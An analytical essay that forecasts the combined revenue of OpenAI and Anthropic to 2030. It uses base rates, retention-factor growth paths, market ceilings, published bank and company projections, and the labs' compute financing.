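A base rate is useful only if the companies it is drawn from, called the reference class, resemble the company being forecast. Theising and colleagues tested ways of choosing reference classes for sales forecasts, using data on 21,808 US companies. In a good class, about a tenth of actual outcomes fall in the top tenth of the predicted distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. Grouping companies by past operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) worked particularly well.

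Grouping companies by margin is little help with the labs. In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*). Companies that lose nearly twice their revenue are mostly small start-ups, so Anthropic would be compared with firms a tiny fraction of its size.

People who think past companies are a poor guide argue that the labs' growth has not slowed as they have become larger, that each gain in AI capability opens new uses, and that their market is paid work in general.

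### Growth that has not fallen with size

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate grew 3.1× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, according to You and Bye. From January to August 2026 it grew at a pace of 7.5× a year, and by the end of August it was 50 times its level at the start of 2024.

The usual correction, which shrinks growth toward the average, would have given a forecast that was far too low here. With average log growth of 0.10 and a shrinkage factor of 0.30, growth of 3.1× in 2024 gives a forecast of 1.5× for 2025, less than a third of the actual multiple.

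But growth slowed within 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. At the third quarter's growth rate of 48%, doubling takes a little over five months. You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally, because the dates and amounts in the underlying reports are uncertain.

An earlier slowdown turned out to be temporary. OpenAI had about $28 million in revenue in 2022, and ChatGPT raised its annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023. Growth then dropped to about 3× in 2024, before coding agents set off another surge. You and Bye think the present surge could fade in the same way.

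Size may also start to slow the labs' growth later than it does for other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only while others hold most of it. Once they hold a much larger share, their compute growth will depend more closely on how fast the world can produce chips and data centres.

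### Progress, diffusion and successive adoption curves

You and Bye distinguish between growth from progress, where models can do work they could not do before, and growth from diffusion, where more people use what models can already do. A law firm that buys a chatbot its competitors have had for two years is an example of diffusion. If the firm also pays for a new model that can review a whole contract without supervision, the extra revenue comes from progress.

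Adoption of a new product usually follows an S-curve. It is slow at first, speeds up as the product becomes familiar, and flattens when most potential customers have it. If AI as a whole has a single S-curve, the labs' growth will fade as other companies' growth did. But if each new level of capability starts another curve, growth can continue for as long as the models keep improving.

The timing of Anthropic's growth supports the second possibility. Claude Code went on sale in February 2025, but the company's growth sped up sharply only after it released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, late that year. You and Bye suggest that the labs' agents had crossed a threshold of usefulness. Customers may also have needed those months to learn to use agents, in which case some of the jump was diffusion.

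A series of adoption curves keeps growth high only if each adds much more revenue than the last. Suppose that chatbots bring in $10 billion a year once everyone who wants one has one, and coding agents then add $90 billion, so revenue grows tenfold. A third use would have to add $900 billion to raise revenue tenfold again. If it adds $90 billion, as coding did, revenue rises only 1.9×.

The next use may also spread more slowly than coding did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers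 rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Code is unusually easy to check because a programmer can run it, so the speed at which coding agents spread may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread in management or law.

Even in software, output has risen much less than the use of AI. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster, and that it is unclear how much their users benefit.

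This objection applies more to AI's effects on the economy than to the labs' revenue, at least at first. A company that pays by the token pays for the code an agent writes whether or not the code leads to a better product. But it is unlikely to keep increasing its spending for years without some return. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far." The labs' combined revenue then grew 48% in a single quarter, so any backlash was too small or too slow to stop the growth.

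### Paid work as the market, and falling prices

Most companies eventually run out of new customers. Search advertising, for example, can't grow much beyond what businesses are willing to spend on advertising. The labs' market could be far larger, because in principle they can sell AI that does, or helps with, any work people do on a computer.

In October 2025 Epoch AI roughly estimated what that market might soon be worth to OpenAI. It assumed that work people could do remotely makes up about 20% of the $110 trillion world economy, or $22 trillion. If AI made that work 10% more productive, the gain would be $2.2 trillion a year, and a company that captured a tenth of it would earn $220 billion.

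The research firm Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimates that the whole generative AI industry's revenue was approaching $200 billion a year by August 2026. AI has probably not made all computer-based work 10% more productive yet, so customers must either be getting larger gains in a few kinds of work, chiefly coding, or be paying more than a tenth of what they gain, or be paying for gains that have not yet arrived. Only the first explanation would mean that most of the market is still untapped.

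The two labs' annual revenue of $108 billion is about 0.5% of the $22 trillion of work in Epoch AI's estimate, so their market is nowhere near full. But tripling five more times would take their revenue past that total, so a very large market extends fast growth by only a few years.

The value of the work is also a poor guide to what the labs can charge for it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a fixed level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. At that rate, a customer who paid $13 million for some work last year could get it for $1 million now, and would have to buy 39 times as much for the lab's revenue from that work to triple.

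So far the labs have avoided most of this effect by selling newer models at higher prices. Sacra's *Anthropic* lists the company's Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens, five times the price of its Sonnet 5.5. Falling prices also reduce profit less than revenue when they result from lower costs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes earlier price falls to both competition and greater efficiency.

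A lab can charge a high price for a new capability only until someone else offers it for less. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some of Anthropic's customers already build on them. Sacra reports that Cursor, which sells coding software, based its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

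This weakens one of You and Bye's arguments. They expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would keep growing for a while as adoption spread. They add that if the labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stops, AI will still become a trillion-dollar industry. That may be true of the industry, but the labs earn well from wider adoption mainly while progress keeps them ahead. Within months of a halt, customers could get much the same performance from open-weight models, and the labs might have to cut their prices sharply.

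For now, a shortage of computing capacity limits how far prices can fall. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to *The Epoch Brief*, and open-weight models need chips too.

### Dependence on a few customers and investors

程, citing Reuters, reports that two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Anthropic did not name them, but some investors guessed that they were the coding products Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both let users switch between models from different labs.

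Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest customers. Sacra reports that no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the top five together provided about 25%, roughly the share that two customers had provided the year before. In the third quarter, the top five provided 21%.

Few of these customers have committed to stay. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to book, less than its revenue for that quarter alone. Kahn reports that the company is offering discounts to large customers that accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Anthropic also believes that customers accounting for 5–7% of its revenue broke its usage policies or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Stricter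 enforcement could therefore reduce growth too.

AI labs can also lose customers by moving into new uses. Sacra reports that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI when Anthropic launched a product for lawyers.

Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Google owns part of the company, rents it computing capacity, sells its models and competes with it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the owners of its non-voting shares are primarily "strategic business partners". Critics of such arrangements worry that the money suppliers invest comes back to them as revenue.

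If Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Google's cloud, however, Google's revenue rises and Anthropic's does not. Circular funding could inflate a lab's revenue only if investors or the companies they fund used the money to buy the lab's models. Many AI start-ups do pay for models with venture capital, but the share of the labs' revenue that comes from them is unknown. Circular funding is therefore a more serious problem for judging whether the labs can pay for compute than for judging demand for AI.

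### How much the labs' growth should change the estimate

Suppose that, before anyone looks at its revenue, a lab has a 5% chance of being exceptional, meaning that its growth will slow far less than past companies' growth did. Suppose also that an exceptional lab has a 30% chance of growing as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic have, and an ordinary lab has a 1% chance. Out of 1,000 labs, we would expect 50 to be exceptional and 15 of those to grow this fast, along with 9.5 of the 950 ordinary labs. The chance that a lab growing this fast is exceptional would then be 15 ÷ 24.5, or 61%.

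But most people became interested in these two labs because the labs had already grown. If ten ordinary start-ups each have a 1% chance of such growth, the chance that at least one of them achieves it is about 10%, and that one will get the attention. Using 10% instead of 1% changes the calculation to 15 ÷ (15 + 95) and lowers the probability to 14%.

The selection effect changes the answer so much because the answer depends on how many times likelier the growth is for an exceptional lab than for an ordinary one. If an exceptional lab has a 30% chance of such growth, seeing it multiplies the odds that the lab is exceptional by 30 when an ordinary lab's chance is 1%, but by only 3 when it is 10%. Assuming a higher chance for exceptional labs makes less difference. With the ordinary lab's chance at 10%, raising the exceptional lab's from 30% to 60% increases the probability that the lab is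 exceptional only from 14% to 24%.

Whether the correction is fair depends on what the 5% means. If it is the chance that at least one of the ten start-ups is exceptional, each has a chance of only about 0.5%. Using that figure with the original 1% gives 13% for the one that grew, almost the same as the corrected answer. If each start-up had a separate 5% chance, picking out the fastest grower would not bias the estimate, and 61% would still be right. The lower answer seems more appropriate for anyone who had no opinion about the labs until their revenue grew so fast, because a 5% prior chosen afterwards probably already reflects some of that growth.

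The labs' growth after people singled them out is better evidence. Epoch AI picked out OpenAI in October 2025 and expected it to miss its projections, but the company's run rate then grew 2.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 14% probability that a lab is exceptional, then sees another full year of hypergrowth, which an exceptional lab again has a 30% chance of achieving. The probability that the lab is exceptional rises to 83% if ordinary companies that have just tripled from a base of billions have a 1% chance of doubling again, but only to 32% if they have a 10% chance.

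Nobody knows which of those two figures is closer to the truth, because so few companies have tripled their revenue at that size. OpenAI and Anthropic are also not independent cases, since coding agents drove much of the growth at both.

### Whole industries and product lines

Company totals can hide fast growth, because a large company's older products dilute the growth of a new one. Figures for whole markets and single product lines avoid this problem. The table uses Amazon's and Apple's annual reports, advertising figures from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (a trade group), and official US electricity statistics.

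| Case | Period | Rise | Average growth multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity output | 1902–1929 | 6 to 117 billion kWh | 1.12× |
| Amazon's cloud business | 2016–2024 | $12.2 to $107.6 billion | 1.31× |
| US mobile advertising | 2013–2016 | $7.1 to $36.6 billion | 1.73× |
| Apple's iPhone sales | fiscal 2009–2012 | $13.0 to $80.5 billion | 1.84× |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, combined run rate | start of 2024 to start of 2026 | $2.1 to $30 billion | 3.8× |

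The iPhone is the closest precedent here for what OpenAI planned in 2025. Its sales rose 6.2-fold in three years from $13 billion, and OpenAI projected a 7.7-fold rise from the same starting point. Apple's total sales took eight years to grow from about $10 billion to $100 billion. Comparing OpenAI only with whole companies leaves out fast growth in single products, so it makes growth like OpenAI's look rarer than it is.

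Both mobile examples then slowed abruptly. iPhone sales grew only 13% in fiscal 2013, and US mobile advertising grew 36% in 2017 after growing 77% the year before. Both are also famous successes, and a fair comparison group would include products that people expected to spread but that did not.

Early internet advertising grew even faster, from a much smaller base. US spending on it rose from about $0.27 billion in 1996 to $8.1 billion in 2000, or 2.3× a year, then fell by a quarter in two years. Many of the advertisers were internet start-ups spending their investors' money, and they stopped buying when they could no longer raise more. AI start-ups that pay for models with venture capital could also stop buying if they lose their funding.

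*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, two general-purpose technologies that people can use in most parts of the economy. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and took about 20 years to reach half, partly because owners had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine. Coding agents did not face that delay, because they run on computers that programmers already have. Using AI to reorganise a hospital or an insurer may be more like rebuilding a factory.

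In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers this comparison sound unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI, breaks the pattern. Past industries would then be a poor guide, because none of their products could improve themselves. Until then, the industry figures suggest that a very successful new product can grow its revenue 1.7–1.8× a year for three years, but they include no example of 3× a year from a base as large as the labs' present revenue.

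### Evidence from the next few quarters

| Measure | Suggests the labs are different | Suggests ordinary slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue growth per quarter | Stays above 32%, which triples revenue in a year | Falls below 19%, which is less than doubling in a year |
| Response to a much better model | Growth jumps, as it did in early 2026 | Little change |
| Source of new revenue | Large sales in fields such as law, finance and research | Still mostly coding |
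| Price cuts | Usage rises by more than prices fall | Revenue falls, or customers move to open-weight models |
| Long-term contracts | Large customers commit to several years of spending | Customers keep their freedom to leave |

A shortage of compute could slow revenue growth just as a shortage of customers would. Demand is still strong if labs are turning customers away or limiting their usage, but adoption is probably slowing if labs have spare capacity and are cutting prices to fill it.

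Combined revenue of about $40 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 would mean growth had continued at the third quarter's rate, and less than $32 billion would mean growth was slower than hypergrowth. Either result could easily be misleading, because it would cover only one quarter.

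## Revenue paths to 2030 under different rates of slowing

A simple projection of slowing growth needs only the first year's growth multiple, m, and the retention factor, ρ (rho), which is the share of one year's log growth that remains the next year. If revenue triples in the first year, log growth is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At ρ = 0.5, log growth falls to 0.55 in the second year and 0.27 in the third, so revenue grows 1.73× and then 1.32×.

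### How the projection works

Log growth is ln m in the first year, ρ ln m in the second, ρ² ln m in the third, and so on. Adding up the years gives total log growth, and undoing the logarithm gives the level that revenue approaches:

total log growth = ln m × (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = ln m ÷ (1 − ρ)

final revenue = starting revenue × m^(1/(1 − ρ))

This works only if ρ is below 1. At ρ = 1 growth never slows, and revenue has no limit.

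Revenue is proportional to its starting level, but ρ affects it through the exponent. A company that triples its revenue in the first year eventually reaches 4.8 times its starting revenue if ρ is 0.3, 9 times if it is 0.5, and 243 times if it is 0.8. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases revenue after four years by 39%, as much as starting from $150 billion instead of $108 billion. The disputed $20 billion of OpenAI's run rate affects the result about as much as raising ρ from 0.50 to 0.55.

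In the formula, growth falls toward zero, although a mature company's revenue usually keeps growing with the economy. If growth falls toward 5% a year instead, revenue after four years is 13% higher at ρ = 0.3 and 5% higher at ρ = 0.8. These differences are small compared with the effect of changing ρ.

### Estimating the retention factor

The table shows growth multiples from four companies' annual reports. For the rest of Nvidia's current year, it uses the company's forecast. The last column gives the constant ρ that would take log growth from its value in the first year to its value in the last.

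| Company | Growth multiple in each year | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2004–2008 | 2.18, 1.92, 1.73, 1.56, 1.31 | 0.77 |
| Facebook (now Meta), 2010–2015 | 2.54, 1.88, 1.37, 1.55, 1.58, 1.44 | 0.83 |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2024–2027 | 2.26, 2.14, 1.65, 1.96 | 0.94 |
| Gilead, 2014–2016 | 2.22, 1.31, 0.93 | 0.34, then negative |

Google's growth comes closest to the smooth slowing in the formula. Its ρ was between 0.82 and 0.84 for three consecutive years, then dropped to 0.61 in the 2008 recession. Without 2008, its average ρ rises to 0.83. Facebook's growth nearly halved in 2012 and then recovered, and Nvidia's sped up this year, so an average over several years can hide large swings in both directions.

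The first three companies give a figure that is too high for a forecast, because they are famous for having kept growing. Someone looking for fast-growing companies in 2004 could not have known that Google would be the one to study. Epoch AI found three companies that doubled their revenue from more than $10 billion, Nvidia, Gilead and Cheniere, and revenue at the last two soon fell. Someone making a forecast for all three when their revenue had just doubled should have expected a much lower ρ than Nvidia's.

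Data from ordinary companies underestimate how much very fast growth persists from one year to the next. The correlation of 0.30 that Mauboussin and colleagues found between one year's sales growth and the next comes mostly from companies whose growth was close to average. If such a company grows 10% when the average is 6%, a favourable exchange rate could account for the whole difference, which would then disappear the next year. Luck of that size explains almost none of the growth of a company that has tripled its revenue by selling more of its product, so more of that growth should last.

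The right value for the labs is therefore probably between 0.3 and 0.8. A middle value of 0.5 is a judgement, and there is no dataset of companies that tripled revenue from a base of billions to test it against.

### Three paths from $108 billion

The low, middle and high paths start from OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four. All three assume that revenue triples in the first year. They illustrate how much the rate of slowing matters. The figures are annualised revenue in billions of dollars.

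| Path | Third quarter 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (ρ = 0.3) | 108 | 324 | 450 | 497 | 512 | 519 |
| Middle (ρ = 0.5) | 108 | 324 | 561 | 739 | 847 | 972 |
| High (ρ = 0.8) | 108 | 324 | 780 | 1,576 | 2,766 | 26,244 |

On the low path, the labs' revenue growth quickly becomes unexceptional, at 39% in the second year and 10% in the third. On the high path, revenue more than doubles in each of the first three years and grows 75% in the fourth.

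If revenue only doubles in the first year, the same retention factors give much lower figures.

| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (ρ = 0.3) | 216 | 266 | 283 | 288 | 291 |
| Middle (ρ = 0.5) | 216 | 305 | 363 | 396 | 432 |
| High (ρ = 0.8) | 216 | 376 | 586 | 836 | 3,456 |

If revenue doubles and its growth then fades slowly, it reaches $836 billion in 2030, almost the same as if it triples and its growth then fades moderately ($847 billion). So even an accurate revenue figure for 2027 would leave most of the uncertainty about 2030 in place. Estimating ρ requires growth rates for at least two successive years.

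Tripling is a reasonable first-year assumption, but it suits the middle path best. Combined revenue grew 48% in the third quarter of 2026. If that quarterly growth starts fading immediately, revenue over the next year multiplies by 2.2 at an annual ρ of 0.3, by 2.8 at 0.5 and by 3.9 at 0.8. Carrying those multiples forward gives 2030 revenue of about $330 billion, $750 billion and $6.1 trillion, respectively. This range is wider than the one in the first table, which uses the same first-year multiple for every path.

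The labs' own expectations for the end of 2026 are nearer the top of that range. Anthropic expected its run rate to pass $100 billion this year, according to 金融界's *Anthropic年化营收预计突破千亿美元，OpenAI预计2030年营收达3500亿美元* (2026), which cites the New York Times. OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026). Together that is $170 billion in December. Measured from the middle of the third quarter, about four months earlier, this is growth of 3.9× a year. Growth would be slower if OpenAI's $70 billion includes money that its partners keep, as the disputed September figure did.

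### Ceilings on the market

A path can be arithmetically consistent and still require customers to spend more money than exists. The table compares 2030 revenue on the first set of paths with five yardsticks at roughly their present size. World output and the share of it that people could produce remotely are Epoch AI's estimates. The figure for wages assumes that workers receive about half the value of that output. The figure for software spending is a 2025 forecast for 2026 by Gartner, a technology research firm, and the figure for the largest company is Amazon's 2025 revenue.

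| Yardstick | Size per year | Low path | Middle path | High path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Output of remote-compatible work | $22 trillion | 2.3% | 3.9% | 13% |
| Wages for that work | about $11 trillion | 4.7% | 7.7% | 25% |
| World software spending | about $1.4 trillion | 37% | 61% | 198% |
| Revenue of the largest company | $0.72 trillion | 71% | 118% | 386% |

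The low and middle paths fit under most of these ceilings. On the middle path, the two labs would have average revenue of about $420 billion each, which is what Nvidia expects this fiscal year. But together they would take in three fifths as much as the world now spends on all software, so much of the money would have to come from other budgets, such as wages or outside services.

The high path requires companies to pay for AI out of their wage bills on a large scale, and the labs to keep a good share of what their customers gain. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that users' gains from AI, beyond what they pay, are about ten times its revenue. At that ratio, revenue of $2.8 trillion would imply gains of about $28 trillion, more than all remote-compatible work now produces. Either the labs would have to capture much more of the value than they seem to now, or AI would have to greatly increase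 world output.

Four years of the high path are therefore conceivable, but the same ρ could not hold for much longer in an economy like today's. Revenue would pass the $11 trillion wage bill in a little over eight years and eventually approach a limit of $26 trillion, almost a quarter of world output.

If revenue tripled every year without slowing, it would grow from $108 billion to $79 trillion in six years and match world output four months later. You and Bye also estimated about six years, and noted that on this trend the top labs are one or two years from matching the largest technology companies. In less than four years, the labs' revenue would equal the amount the world economy now grows in a year.

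Companies' own estimates of their markets are much less useful as ceilings, because a huge potential market shows only that market size won't limit a company's growth. Anthropic was likely to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*). Uber claimed a $6 trillion market, but its 2024 revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that.

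### Weighting the paths

The growth records of past companies can provide a rough starting probability for each path, and by that standard even the low path is ambitious. After the first year, revenue has to grow 16.5% a year for three years on the low path, 38% on the middle path and 104% on the high path. Mauboussin and colleagues examined 2,152 three-year cases of companies with sales above $50 billion. After inflation, sales grew by more than 15% a year in 128 cases (6%), by more than 35% in nine (0.4%) and by more than 45% in none.

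These proportions are too low for the labs, because hardly any of the 2,152 companies had just tripled their revenue. How far to adjust them depends on whether past companies are a fair guide to the labs. Bayes' rule can combine the record of past companies with the labs' own recent growth. Suppose a forecaster expects 90% of companies that reached the labs' size by growing very fast to follow the low path, 9% the middle and 1% the high. The labs' growth sped up in 2025 instead of slowing, and the forecaster judges that this had a 5% chance of happening to a company on the low path, 15% on the middle and 50% on the high.

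| Path | Starting probability | Chance of the labs' record | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 4.50% | 71% |
| Middle | 9% | 15% | 1.35% | 21% |
| High | 1% | 50% | 0.50% | 8% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 6.35%. With these weights, mean revenue in 2030 is about $760 billion, while the median is the low path's $512 billion. The high path has only an 8% chance but contributes $218 billion to the mean, more than the middle path.

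All the probabilities in this example are invented, and the mean is very sensitive to the least certain of them. Raising the high path's starting probability from 1% to 2%, and lowering the low path's by one percentage point, increases the mean by $150 billion to $910 billion but doesn't change the median. There are too few precedents to tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, so forecasters who agree on almost everything else could still have means that far apart.

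The mean is far above the median because raising ρ adds much more revenue than lowering it by the same amount removes. If revenue triples in the first year, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts 2030 revenue by about $420 billion, from $847 billion to $425 billion, while raising it to 0.8 adds $1.9 trillion. This is partly because growth compounds, so an extra year of fast growth multiplies the revenue already reached. A higher ρ also makes growth fade more slowly in every later year, and equal increases in ρ add more log growth as ρ approaches 1.

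Growth among ordinary companies is also skewed, though less so. In Mauboussin and colleagues' full sample, mean sales growth over three years was 8.1% a year and the median was 5.4%.

Revenue doesn't fall in any of the three paths, although 41% of the companies above $50 billion had lower inflation-adjusted sales after three years. A fuller forecast would include a path in which revenue declines, perhaps because customers move to cheaper models. Giving a 10% chance to revenue of $150 billion in 2030, and reducing the other weights in proportion, would lower the mean to about $700 billion but leave the median at $512 billion.

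An investor who can lose only their investment has reason to care about the mean outcome, since a small chance of the high path may justify the price. The low path matters more for a lab that must pay fixed bills every year.

### Published projections to 2030

Goldman Sachs analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to reach about $685 billion in 2030, including $586 billion from business customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). Goldman gave the yearly figures to potential investors orally, and 鲍 (2026) reports them in *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书*.

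金融界 reports that OpenAI's projections for 2026 and 2030 come from company material that the Financial Times obtained. *Presse* (dpa-AFX, 2026) gives the company's target for 2027, which *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes as unverified.

| Forecast (billions of dollars) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, for Anthropic | 52 | 136 | | 442 | 685 |
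| Anthropic's own | | | 190–200 | | |
| OpenAI's own | 36 | 105 | | | 350 |

OpenAI has raised its 2030 revenue forecast since May, when it was $284 billion. Goldman forecasts more revenue for Anthropic than the company does. Anthropic forecasts $190-200 billion for 2028, according to sources in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026). Goldman's path would reach at least $245 billion that year if growth slows steadily between 2027 and 2029.

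Goldman expects Anthropic's growth to slow sharply in 2027 and gently after that. Growth would drop from about 11× in 2026 to 2.6×, a ρ of only 0.40. From then until 2030, ρ would average about 0.77, the same as Google's between 2004 and 2008. But Google's revenue was about $3.2 billion in 2004, whereas Anthropic's would be $136 billion in 2027.

Goldman is also helping to sell Anthropic's shares, and Dechow, Hutton and Sloan found that analysts at firms in that position made the most optimistic growth forecasts. Stanciuc reports that New Constructs, a research firm with no role in the sale, valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of the value at which the company was marketing its shares. That valuation depends on future costs as well as sales, so it doesn't translate into a revenue path.

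Goldman's figure of $52 billion for 2026, on the other hand, looks cautious. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $18.8 billion for the fourth quarter. At October's annual run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic would bring in about $20 billion a quarter even without further growth.

Goldman's forecast for Anthropic and OpenAI's forecast for itself add up to $1.04 trillion of revenue in 2030, about a fifth more than the middle path and well under half of the high path. Nobody has published that total as a forecast, and it may be too high if each forecast assumes that its lab will win customers from the other.

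The two projections for 2027 add up to $241 billion, which implies growth of about 2.5× over the next year. Reaching $1.04 trillion in 2030 would then require a ρ of nearly 0.7. With the same first year and a ρ of 0.5, combined revenue in 2030 would be about $600 billion. The difference of more than $400 billion a year depends on how quickly growth slows after 2027, which is the part of a forecast that stock analysts have usually got most wrong.

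## How revenue pays for compute

A lab can pay for compute with money it has earned, raised, borrowed or saved:

compute spending = revenue − other costs + new shares sold + new borrowing + cash drawn down

This budget identity always holds, so if revenue comes in $10 billion below plan, the lab must cut other costs by $10 billion, find the money elsewhere, or buy less compute. The table shows the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed for the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars. Costs exclude non-cash items such as shares given to employees.

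| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Compute | 9.9 | not public |
| Other costs | 4.6 | not public |
| All costs | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| Adjusted operating result | +2.5 | −10.9 |

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Including that amount, its compute bill for nine months was $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculates that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025.

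Anthropic officially reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. That includes $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, which Nolan notes did not use cash, and roughly $1 billion of pay in shares. Without those items, revenue from customers covered all of Anthropic's compute and left $2.5 billion over. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which occurred mainly because the company had become more valuable.

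OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs, so investors have to supply the rest. Its adjusted loss grew in a quarter from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The Financial Times put the unadjusted operating loss at $13.5 billion, as reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

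### What the labs have raised

At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and about $14.8 billion of unused credit, or $146.6 billion in all. Most of this came from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had spent very little of the money they invested.

Anthropic then listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November. The offering was for 980 million shares at $83 each, including 24 million sold by existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). The banks could buy another 147 million from the company and apparently bought them all, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a final count of 1.127 billion shares. The offering therefore raised $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to Anthropic before fees. Seven chip and cloud suppliers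 bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Adding both sums to the cash and investments Anthropic held in September gives it about $250 billion.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and $11 billion in November. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that up to $9 billion more could follow. At OpenAI's September rate of spending, the March money could run out as early as 2028, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI has since raised its estimate of this year's spending.

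### Why revenue growth counts twice

Revenue brings in cash, and its growth also determines how much investors and lenders will advance. The second effect can be larger. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or 18.5 times its October run rate, and it raised $117.6 billion by selling roughly 8% of the company. Suppose its run rate rises by almost a quarter, to $100 billion, but growth slows so much that investors will pay only six times revenue. The company would then be worth $600 billion, and selling the same share would raise $47 billion, 60% less than the listing did.

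Some of Anthropic's suppliers have written this dependence into contracts. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing through 2030, but Zinner reports that Google can defer money if Anthropic misses revenue targets for the previous twelve months. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity. The chip company Broadcom offers up to $42 billion in notes that pay the rent on chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so $1 billion of rent paid this way becomes a debt of $1.54 billion after five years.

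OpenAI has also raised its planned compute spending along with its revenue forecast for 2030. It told investors in February to expect compute spending of around $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Despite this increase, its forecast of how much cash it would use up over five years fell from $305 billion to $278 billion.

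### Short notice, long contracts and dedicated sites

Labs can rent compute at short notice, sign contracts for several years, or arrange sites of their own. Short-term capacity is the easiest to give up and the most expensive. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of it in the third quarter, half of its compute bill, and wrote that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that compute cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second.

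Anthropic has not published the premium it paid for short-term capacity. If the premium was 50%, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and saving $1.7 billion would have turned the operating loss into a profit of $1.1 billion.

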